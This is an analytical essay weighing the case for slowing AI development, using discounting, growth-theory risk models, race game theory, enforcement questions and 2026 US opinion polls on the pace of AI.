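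Raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% is worth exactly ten million years of delay, and raising it from 90% to 91% is worth 11 million. A two-year delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of survival by about two in a billion. People who count only themselves and their contemporaries should require an improvement millions of times larger.

The result depends on the assumption that distant years count as much as near ones and that humanity will live to see them. A constant, permanent yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as a discount rate, because both shrink the expected value of later years. The next table shows how long a delay is worth accepting to raise the chance of surviving advanced AI from 90% to 91%.

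| Assumption about the future | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| A billion years of equal value | 11 million years |
| A million years of equal value | 11,000 years |
| Discounting, or a lasting extinction risk, of 0.01% a year | 110 years |
| The same at 0.1% a year | 11 years |
| The same at 1% a year | 1.1 years |
| The same at 5% a year | Less than 3 months |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, one percentage point of safety is worth about a year's delay, so the impersonal view justifies about as much delay as the view limited to people alive now. The case against discounting is strong if discounting means caring less about people because they live later. Leigh calculates that at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all eight billion people alive today.

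A lasting risk of extinction is harder to dismiss because it is a forecast, not a moral attitude. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity would last another thousand years on average. The philosopher David Thorstad has used this point to argue against the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. That claim depends on humanity being in a dangerous period that will end, often called the "time of perils".

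Bostrom's argument also assumes that the delay lowers the total risk. If a slowdown prolongs other dangers, it could make extinction more likely.

### Risk per year and risk per step

The main challenge from growth theory starts with that possibility. The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that people who care only about humanity's long-term survival should often want faster technological progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish two kinds of danger:

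- State risk comes from being in a certain situation and accumulates with time. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid impact, which becomes more likely the longer people go without a way to deflect asteroids. Existing nuclear arsenals pose a similar risk.
- Step risk comes from moving to a new situation, such as training a more capable AI than anyone has built before.

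Trammell and Aschenbrenner first suppose that all the risk is state risk, with a yearly hazard δ(A) that depends on the level of technology, A. The time spent near each level is inversely proportional to the speed of progress, so the total hazard is:

∫ δ(A)/(speed at A) dA

Doubling the speed at every level halves the total hazard. This holds even if the next levels are more dangerous than the present one, as long as the world would have passed through them anyway. Stopping forever is the worst policy, because any constant yearly hazard eventually leads to catastrophe.

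This simple model gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the hazard. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rises at first and then falls, which they call an existential risk Kuznets curve after a similar pattern in pollution. How fast it falls depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain in the long run.

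In their example, where γ is 1.5 and the hazard today is 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by 0.7 percentage points. At Bostrom's exchange rate, even this small improvement would be worth millions of years of delay.

The result changes if the danger is step risk, meaning that each new technology carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, because speeding up then doesn't change the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalize this by making the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. If spending on safety stays the same, doubling the speed multiplies the total hazard of reaching a given level of technology by 2^(ζ−1), so the total halves if ζ is 0, stays the same if it is 1, and doubles if it is 2. A planner who responds to faster progress with stricter safety measures can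 make acceleration safer even when ζ is well above 1. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, because it assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That is true of monitoring sewage for new viruses, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed can be in the middle. Suppose the world has to cross a dangerous stretch of progress that would take 20 years at the current speed. Existing dangers add a hazard of 0.1% a year. Progress at the current speed adds another 0.4% a year, and this figure quadruples whenever the speed doubles.

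| Speed | Years to cross | Hazard from time | Hazard from progress | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 10 | 1% | 16% | 15.6% |
| Current | 20 | 2% | 8% | 9.5% |
| Half | 40 | 4% | 4% | 7.7% |
| A quarter | 80 | 8% | 2% | 9.5% |
| Permanent stop | Never | Grows without limit | None | Certain eventually |

Halving the speed is safest here, while cutting it to a quarter is no better than leaving it unchanged. In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it, faster growth makes them less safe. Their theory doesn't determine whether AI development is above or below that rate.

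### Does the argument apply to an AI slowdown?

Some readers have drawn much stronger conclusions. Web Smith, in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), wrote that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions". James Pethokoukis, discussing the 2024 version in Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, suggested that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". But according to a passage that Smith reprints, faster growth raises step risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. A race in which developers test each model less carefully because the next one is already in training could easily meet that condition.

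The argument for acceleration also concerns technology as a whole, while mutual restraint would slow AI capabilities and let safety research, vaccines and institutions continue to improve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks over time as 1/(1 + t)², regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the chance of permanent survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the safety factor shrinks too slowly to offset it, and the chance is zero.

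The distinction between AI and other technology is less clear if AI will drive most other progress. Matthew Barnett, who favors faster AI development, argues that general-purpose AI agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, and that specialized medical systems couldn't replace them. A long halt to AI might then also delay defenses against other dangers.

The assumption of a planner is another weak point, because no planner controls the AI race. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing down can lower the total risk if policy fails badly enough for long enough. Such a failure is plausible when competing companies would each bear only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe. Their result is also of little use to someone who thinks policy is poor now but could improve during a slowdown.

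Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model, in which consumption drove the risk. According to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, he thought the most worrying dangers come from technology itself, so consuming less might not reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model meets this objection because it has technology raise the hazard directly. The model still assumes that money can buy enough safety, which is uncertain for AI.

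In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion, a reader asked what follows if the present is fairly safe and the coming peak of risk is very high. If the world has to cross the peak eventually, crossing it quickly still reduces state risk. But people could decide not to cross it. If the hazard were 0.01% a year, a world that stopped advancing would last 10,000 years on average. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries might well prefer that to a crossing that humanity had only a 1% chance of surviving. On the total view, the crossing is better if survival would bring a billion years, since a 1% chance of that gives an expected ten million years. People who give the most weight to future generations therefore have the strongest reason to oppose a permanent halt.

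A temporary slowdown is much easier to defend. Suppose that dangers other than AI pose a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year and that advanced AI would end them at once, an assumption that favors speed. A two-year delay then reduces humanity's chance of survival by about 0.2%. If racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the delay has to lower that risk to about 9.8% to break even. This loss is far greater than that of the two years themselves, but still small compared with the improvement Amodei expects from an extra year or two. A 50-year delay would have to lower the risk to about 5.4%.

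AI itself also poses both kinds of risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that a model already in use can cause a catastrophe in any month, so slowing down adds months of that danger. The danger of each new step stays the same unless safety research reduces it. Gan's scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed for 18 months. The final model's hazard would then be 57 times the level allowed by a cap of about 1% a month. To meet the cap, safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times, which would take 17.2 months if it used all the company's computing power and was as productive as the scenario assumes.

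In that scenario, a developer that does safety research first and then repeats the normal course of development can cut the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if the research is considerably less productive than assumed. This delays the final model by at most a year. As Gan stresses, nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the result shows only how a slowdown could greatly reduce step risk.

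### If AI systems replace humanity

Estimates that human extinction would destroy an astronomical amount of value assume that nobody else would use the future humans lost. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that this assumption holds for a large asteroid impact but not for AI. AI systems able to destroy humanity would presumably build a civilization of their own and might spread through the universe. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today but wouldn't end the history of intelligent life that began on Earth.

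Critics reply that a universe full of machines without consciousness would be worth nothing. Barnett thinks this is confused. He sees no reason why only biological brains should produce moral value, and thinks highly sophisticated AI agents could have it too. Bostrom's larger estimate of the lives lost to delay also depends on computers being able to support minds that matter morally, although he was thinking of simulated humans.

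Even if AI successors mattered, their future might be worth less than ours. If it were worth 99% as much, reducing the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of about 100,000 years under the billion-year assumptions. The stakes would stop being astronomical only if the two futures were almost exactly equal in expected value. Charlie Guthmann, one of Barnett's readers, expected an AI that wiped out humanity to do much worse by his values, and worried that the minds it created might suffer.

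Barnett replies that nobody can predict effects over billions of years. An advocate of delay would have to show that it permanently improved the far future and didn't just postpone an inevitable transition to a world run by AI. Without such evidence, he thinks the comparison should depend on people alive now. He would accept a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that lowered it by one. He thinks actual delays would achieve very little, because people have made aircraft, cars and electricity safer mainly by using them widely and fixing the problems that appeared.

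## Who would lead, and how restraint would work in practice

Barnett objects to delay because he thinks everyone would lose by it. Other opponents of restraint could accept slower progress, but not if it let the wrong side get ahead. In the race model's terms, they care most about W, the value of winning, and L, the harm from losing.

### The case for an American or democratic lead

Aschenbrenner gave this argument its best-known form in 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He starts from the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed much of the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 soldiers. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be just as decisive, even against a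 country with nuclear weapons, because swarms of tiny drones might find and disable them. A dictator who won the race to superintelligence might rule forever, since robot soldiers and police wouldn't rebel.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government worried enough about superintelligence to sign one would also see how much it could gain by breaking it. But he takes the danger of losing control seriously, and thinks the United States might have to pause development for six months at a critical moment. A country can pause that long and stay ahead if its lead is two years, but not if it is two months. So he wants the leader to be far enough ahead to slow down alone. He could accept that a treaty kept by both sides would be better for both than a race, because his objection is that they wouldn't keep it.

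Anthropic presents a current version of the case through two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chip exports and stops Chinese firms from copying American models, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, the United States does nothing and Chinese firms catch up. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, told Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment that AI systems dominated by China would spread the Chinese Communist Party's values around the world. The economics writer Noah Smith worries in Noahpinion that a country with much better AI might be able to hack its rival's banks and wipe out the savings in them, and he sees no equivalent of mutually assured destruction to deter it.

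The economist Tyler Cowen also values the lead for cultural reasons. He told Sullivan and Finer (2026) in *AI With a Western Soul* that the smartest AI systems are Western in outlook, and he considers this arguably "the biggest soft power win in all of human history". When the company heads backed pacing in September, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with President Trump on the need to win.

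Some people who make this argument profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promote it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Their financial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but Aschenbrenner's fears about dictatorship could be justified even if companies profit from the argument.

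### If a rival's victory is nearly as bad as catastrophe

Suppose that losing the race costs a side 90 instead of 2, while catastrophe still costs 100, winning is worth 10 and the risk is 5%. A side with a chance q of winning a mutual race then expects:

0.95 × (10q − 90(1 − q)) − 5 = 95q − 90.5

With even odds of winning, each side's expected loss from racing is 43, up from 1.2 before. Mutual restraint, worth 0, is now much better for both. A side would prefer racing to a reliable treaty only if it thought its chance of winning was above 95%, compared with 60.5% when the penalty for losing was 2.

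Under an unreliable treaty, the rival could secretly break away and win, and the side that kept its word would then expect to lose 90.5. The table shows how much of this risk that side should accept before it prefers to race.

| Chance of winning a mutual race | Value of a mutual race | Treaty is better if the chance of a successful breakaway is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −81.0 | 90% |
| 50% | −43.0 | 48% |
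| 80% | −14.5 | 16% |
| 90% | −5.0 | 6% |

For Americans who dread a Chinese victory, racing is the better choice only if they are confident of winning or think China would probably get away with cheating. An American who puts the chance of winning at 90% and the chance of China getting away with cheating at 10% should prefer to race. Someone who sees a 50% chance of winning should sign a treaty even if it has a 40% chance of failing.

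When defeat is worse, each side also has to be surer that its rival will hold back before it does the same. At a 15% risk the game is still a stag hunt, but a side now has to be 87% sure, up from 44% when defeat meant a loss of 2.

These results depend on treating defeat as almost as bad as catastrophe. In a footnote to *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that human extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary, since people who survive a tyranny may outlast it. If catastrophe were scored at −900, ten times as bad as defeat, even racing alone would have a negative expected value at any risk of catastrophe above 1.1%.

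### Would the winner get what it wanted?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning would bring the power that advocates of racing expect. A "decisive strategic advantage" means enough of a lead to dominate the whole world. They argue that a small lead might not be enough for this and that a large one would be hard to keep:

- Rivals can steal models. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies stand at about level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop the most determined attack by a powerful state.
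- A rival could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers, as Katzke and Futerman also warned.
- If AI improves itself so fast that one country pulls far ahead, that country is also more likely to lose control of it, and then nobody has the advantage.

Their argument changes the payoffs in four steps. The numbers show only the order in which a side ranks the outcomes.

| View of the race | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
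|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Mutual restraint beats mutual racing in every row, so the steps assume the Pareto claim and address whether restraint would be stable. Some advocates of racing would reject the first row. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes American and Chinese goals for the world order as fundamentally at odds, and AI as a means of shaping that order. A government that wants to set the world's rules and believes it would win a race may prefer racing to a stable balance with its rival.

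Recent evidence supports the doubts about a lasting lead. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three months, even as the United States tightened its controls on chips. Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would now be at least twice as long as the lead. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls Washington's belief that it can lock in its advantage hubris.

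A single leader might not be safer either. Mallaby suggests in *The AI Trilemma* that somewhat stronger Chinese AI could be stabilizing, since the only country to drop atomic bombs did so while it had a monopoly on them. The comparison holds only if AI deters attacks as nuclear weapons do, and Smith's point about hacking is a reason to doubt that it does.

### Drexler's larger pie

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) imagined that AI multiplies the world's resources by a thousand. He coined "Paretotopia" for futures in which nearly everyone is far better off than today. In such a future, taking everything is worth only a little more than taking a reasonable share, and trying to take everything risks a conflict that could destroy it all.

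Suppose two sides each start with half of all resources, and each doubling of a side's resources adds the same amount to its well-being. The table shows the change in well-being from today, in natural logarithms.

| Total resources | A side gets half | It gets 90% | It gets 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 0 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| 50% more | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 times more | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

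A side that goes from half of the world's wealth to a tenth is much worse off if total wealth grows by 50%. If total wealth grows a thousandfold, that tenth is 100 times all the wealth in the world today, and 200 times what the side has now.

The risk worth taking for a larger share depends on what happens if the attempt fails. Suppose a failed grab starts a war that leaves both sides as they are today. With 50% growth, a side should try for 90% if the chance of failure is below 59%, but with thousandfold growth, only if it is below 8%. Drexler's point that higher growth lowers the risk worth taking holds up well.

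If failure only means that the rival gets the 90%, the size of the pie makes no difference. Moving from half to 90% is always a gain of 0.59, and falling from half to 10% is always a loss of 1.61. A side should then take the sure half unless its chance of winning is above 73%, which rules out the gamble for equal rivals but not for a strong favorite. In his later article on the idea, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (AI Prospects), Drexler notes that this formula misses the fact that most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than one of $100 million. The more easily people's wants can be satisfied, the stronger his argument is.

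Drexler concedes that a desire for power over others remains a problem. However much wealth grows, only one party can hold first place in the world order. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that today's broad agreement on goods such as health and wealth is weak evidence that people would go on to agree about much else.

His argument is also a more direct case for sharing the gains than for slowing down. A believable promise to share makes defeat less frightening, so each side has less reason to rush. But if even the loser would do well, a low-risk race also becomes more attractive to both sides.

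### Developers who stay out

A real agreement would probably not include every developer, and customers, investors and researchers could move to those outside it. Climate economists call it "leakage" when factories similarly move away from a country that limits emissions. Makers of open models pose a particular difficulty because nobody can recall a model once it is released.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that a slowdown by everyone would lower it to 6%. Suppose also that the delay is as costly as one percentage point of risk. Universal restraint then costs 7 points, compared with 10 for the race. Now let one careless developer stay out. It would have no chance in an all-out race, but it has a chance s of overtaking developers that slow down, and its AI would carry a 20% risk. The total cost of the slowdown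 is:

6(1 − s) + 20s + 1 = 7 + 14s

The last column of the table adds the harm for someone who thinks the outsider's victory would be half as bad as a catastrophe, even if no catastrophe occurred.

| Chance that the outsider overtakes | Cost of catastrophe and delay | Cost if its victory is also half as bad as catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 17.8 |
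| 30% | 11.2 | 23.2 |
| *Everyone races* | *10.0* | *10.0* |

The slowdown becomes worse than the race when the chance of being overtaken exceeds 21%. For someone who also fears the outsider winning, the threshold is just under 6%. Two people who agree about every risk can therefore disagree about a partial slowdown if they feel differently about who wins.

The best evidence that outsiders could overtake the leaders is how quickly Chinese companies closed the gap. But catching up is easier than leading, because followers can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones or steal the stronger models themselves. If the leaders slow down, followers have less to copy.

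Members of an agreement also don't have to slow almost to a stop. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could give up some of that speed advantage without falling behind. The speed of the fastest outsider would then limit how much time the members could gain for safety.

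This reply fails if China can steal American models, and Parrack accepts that the companies are not on track to stop a determined state from doing so. Pacing would give the companies time to improve their security, though they would have to use it for that.

Governments can also change whether models are released openly. Hsu, in *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic*, reports that Chinese authorities have been discussing limits on overseas access to some of the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. The authorities' reasons may have little to do with safety, but such limits would still reduce one kind of leakage.

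### Chips that wait for the limit to end

A limit on training new models doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better algorithms. Suppose that each year the stock of chips doubles and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result. After a two-year halt, a developer could train a model with the equivalent of 16 times as much computing power as before. The developer would skip the intermediate models on which it could have tested its safety methods, so the halt could end with a larger and more dangerous step than any it prevented.

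Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this problem about a halt enforced by threats of sabotage. They expect gains in hardware and algorithms to accumulate until developers can pass the old frontier without large data centers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) offers the World Wide Web as an analogy. The web spread very quickly because people already had the computers and modems it needed. The analogy makes a sudden jump plausible, but it doesn't show how large one would be after a halt in AI development.

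An agreement can reduce the danger by ending gradually. If the permitted computing power doubled every six months, developers would take two years to use up a sixteenfold backlog. Pacing builds up a smaller backlog than a halt because it never stops progress completely.

Chips already in use are harder to deal with. Parrack's version of pacing limits research but lets companies keep selling AI services. If China divided its computing power equally between research and everything else, the United States could match China's research and still have about 17 times as much computing power left over as China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares such capacity to a workforce, since a country with more chips can employ more AI workers. But a company can switch chips from serving customers to training models. Chinese officials would therefore see the American surplus as a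 large reserve for breaking the agreement. Inspectors would have to check how companies use their chips as well as how many they have.

### A ranking frozen in place

If every developer slows by the same proportion, today's leaders stay ahead for longer. That is part of the appeal for Amodei, who argued that rivals would give up little strategic advantage. A country that expects to catch up would lose more. Chinese companies' models have been catching up quickly with American ones, and an equal slowdown would preserve America's nine-to-one advantage in computing power.

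Naval history suggests that followers come to resent such terms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. It halted an expensive building race, but many Japanese officers considered the ratio humiliating, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

Negotiators could instead set a ceiling on capability, so that leaders stop there while others catch up. That shifts the loss to the leaders. For example, an equal slowdown might be worth 4 to the leader and 1 to the follower, while a ceiling might be worth 1 to the leader and 4 to the follower. If a race is worth less than 1 to each, both agreements are Pareto-superior to it. But the leader would prefer the slowdown and the follower the ceiling, so they could still fail to agree on terms.

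The suspicion extends to who writes the rules. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, a Chinese technology newsletter, interpreted the American debate as a struggle over who gets to define danger and regulate the technology. A follower with a real say in setting the thresholds would have less reason to see the debate this way.

### Poorer countries

People in poor countries usually get new technology late, and a slowdown could make them wait longer. Cheap open models are especially important to them. JPMorganChase describes China's strategy as spreading lower-cost, "good enough" models and becoming the preferred supplier of AI infrastructure across much of the developing world. An agreement that restricted open models could deprive clinics and schools in those countries of the systems they can best afford.

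The size of the loss depends on which models the agreement covers. Suppose a poor country can afford a new model three years after its release. A two-year slowdown that starts today and affects only new frontier models would not change what that country can afford for the next three years. After that, it would get each improvement up to two years later than it otherwise would have. Many poor countries are also short of electricity, internet access and trained staff, so some benefits would not reach them sooner even if frontier progress were faster.

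Wealthy countries in an agreement could use the slowdown to adapt existing models to more languages and pay for people in poor countries to use them. This would make some of those people better off than they would be under a race. Without such help, they would bear part of the burden of a decision their governments may have had no say in, although a race would also expose them to a danger they hadn't chosen.

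### Power for the enforcer

Somebody has to inspect data centers, decide what counts as a violation and punish it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply to even quite small violations. An institution with those powers could use them to spy on companies, favor its friends or keep everyone else from using a technology that it still uses itself.

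Governments already have some of this power. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the US government forced Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026, and then restricted OpenAI's. The episode shows that a government can act quickly against companies in its own territory, but it would need far more dangerous tools to stop a foreign project. Under a proposal called mutually assured AI malfunction, states would deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers involved. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a state might attack a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden model there.

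They prefer verification that both sides accept, and note that frontier AI may continue to need large computing clusters, which are fairly easy to monitor. Inspectors would have to learn enough to detect cheating without learning the companies' secrets, and researchers are still working out how to do that. Negotiators could also limit the enforcer's power by dividing it among several governments and making it expire unless they renew it.

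A race also concentrates power. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, the winner would have more power over everyone else than any inspector would. Someone who fears a permanent tyranny therefore has to compare the chance that an enforcer would impose one with the chance that the winner would. A narrow inspection system looks less dangerous than a race, but a single government that enforced the limit on others and exempted itself would have almost as much power as the winner of a race.

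### Could the United States and China agree?

Experts who assessed the idea in the autumn of 2026 disagreed more about whether the two governments would try it than about whether they could gain from it. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) pointed out in early September that Washington faced major decisions about chips and Chinese open models before a visit by Xi Jinping. The Center for American Progress wanted officials to use an AI meeting that month to signal that they took pacing seriously, and warned that important groups might ignore the idea until at least one of the two governments made it a priority. The company heads endorsed pacing on 12 September, but Parekh noted two days later that neither government had joined them.

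Connor Martin, a former Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, was doubtful in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. He described a fatalism in the industry, where people assume that somebody will eventually build whatever is possible. If that is true, an indefinite pause is impractical. He also stressed the money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. James Pethokoukis had been blunter in July, calling a US–China deal to delay superintelligence until 2040 an absurd premise in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*.

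Hal Brands, a foreign policy scholar, was more hopeful. He argued in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that the US can do both if Washington gets serious about securing Chinese restraint in return. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, questioned the common assumption that a deal is impossible. She observed that American companies blame China for the race, but the strongest pressure on them seems to come from one another. If she is right, an American law could relieve much of that pressure before China agreed to anything.

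The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin told Lindsay, in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, that it was "complete BS" to claim China would win if America slowed down. Testimony to Congress by Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gives this some support. Chan said that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use and are not trying to build AGI. They could still change their minds, especially if they saw the United States getting close to it.

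If Chan is right, China would give up little by its own standards if it accepted a limit on frontier research that left both countries free to use AI. That makes agreement look easier, but it also means Chinese leaders may see little danger to avoid and would want something in return. The obvious request is access to advanced chips. Anthropic and Parrack both consider America's advantage in computing power its most important asset, so many American supporters of pacing would be reluctant to grant that access.

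They may also disagree about when to negotiate. Anthropic expects that democracies will have the best chance of engaging China on safety when they are well ahead. Such a lead would give China more to gain from a deal, but it would also make the United States more confident and give it less reason to offer one. The gap in models is down to a few months while the gap in computing power is still large, so each government can find evidence that it is winning. If both expect to win, they will be harder to persuade to make a deal.

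## What polls and race experiments show

The Pareto test usually judges what is better for people by their own preferences. By that measure, mutual restraint is better for everyone only if nobody would prefer mutual racing. Pollsters have asked thousands of Americans about the speed of AI development, but they haven't put this choice to everyone in the world.

### Too fast for most Americans

AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders,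 2026), an Associated Press story, adds that 27% thought the pace was about right.

Two earlier polls included nearly the same question. The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*), and YouGov (2026) asked a sample of Americans for *The Economist* between 29 May and 1 June.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
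|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May–June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The figures in the "too fast" column are similar across the polls, but those in the other columns differ more. Among people who gave one of the three answers, 75% told Pew that AI was moving too fast, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. Some Americans may have become more comfortable with the pace over the summer, or people without a firm view may have picked a middle answer when they had no easy way to say they were unsure. Small changes in a question also matter. When YouGov asked a similar question three weeks before its May–June poll, 71% said "too fast".

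Majorities this large are unusual in American politics, but some people still disagree. If 8% of American adults think AI is developing too slowly, that is about 20 million people.

Only 18% of Americans aged 45 or over told YouGov that AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 28% of younger adults. This is surprising because Bostrom's calculations imply that old people have the most to gain from an early superintelligence. Perhaps older people reject the gamble, as Häggström expected. It seems at least as likely that few of them believe AI will cure aging. If so, the poll reflects their forecasts and is very weak evidence of how they would trade years of life against safety.

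Other questions sound similar but measure something else. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as expected and 8% not as fast. Someone delighted by AI's progress could give the first answer. In the autumn, International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported widespread public fear. This is compatible with AI researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because a person can reasonably fear a 5% chance.

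### From "too fast" to a slowdown

People can think that AI is moving too fast without worrying about catastrophe. They may worry about privacy instead. In the Pew survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. People who want slower progress might also prefer a race to a slowdown run by institutions they distrust. Two-thirds of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well.

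Support is also high when pollsters ask about specific policies:

- Just under two-thirds of 2,000 American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, published the poll.
- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. It had the support of 68% of US voters, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).
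- Over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, as Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported in October.

But in September 2026 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summed up its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. Some people evidently approve of a pause when a pollster describes one but prefer something milder when that is an option. Amodei and Häggström likewise disagree about how much restraint to seek, and a poll that offers only one form of restraint can't settle that question.

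Häggström demands that most of the world's population consent to superintelligence, a condition that is easier to check against these numbers. If more than half of American voters are opposed, developers lack majority consent in the country where most of the leading companies are based.

### Questions that mention a cost

Three polls came closer to the Pareto comparison by pairing each answer with a drawback or a competing aim. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported a Harris poll, and Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported a Fox News poll of registered voters. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reported a survey from August 2026.

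| Poll | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, May 2025 | Go slowly and get AI right the first time, even if this delays breakthroughs: 77% | Develop it quickly to speed breakthroughs, even with mistakes along the way: 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage potential risks: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
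| Rutgers, August 2026 | Regulate AI strictly because of its risks: 59% | Regulate it minimally to promote innovation: 25% |

These answers are better evidence than a simple "too fast", because people chose caution after hearing a reason against it. But the reasons given were mild. "Delays breakthroughs" doesn't convey that patients might die waiting for one, and "mistakes" doesn't suggest the end of humanity. The phrase about getting things right the first time also describes something hardly anybody opposes.

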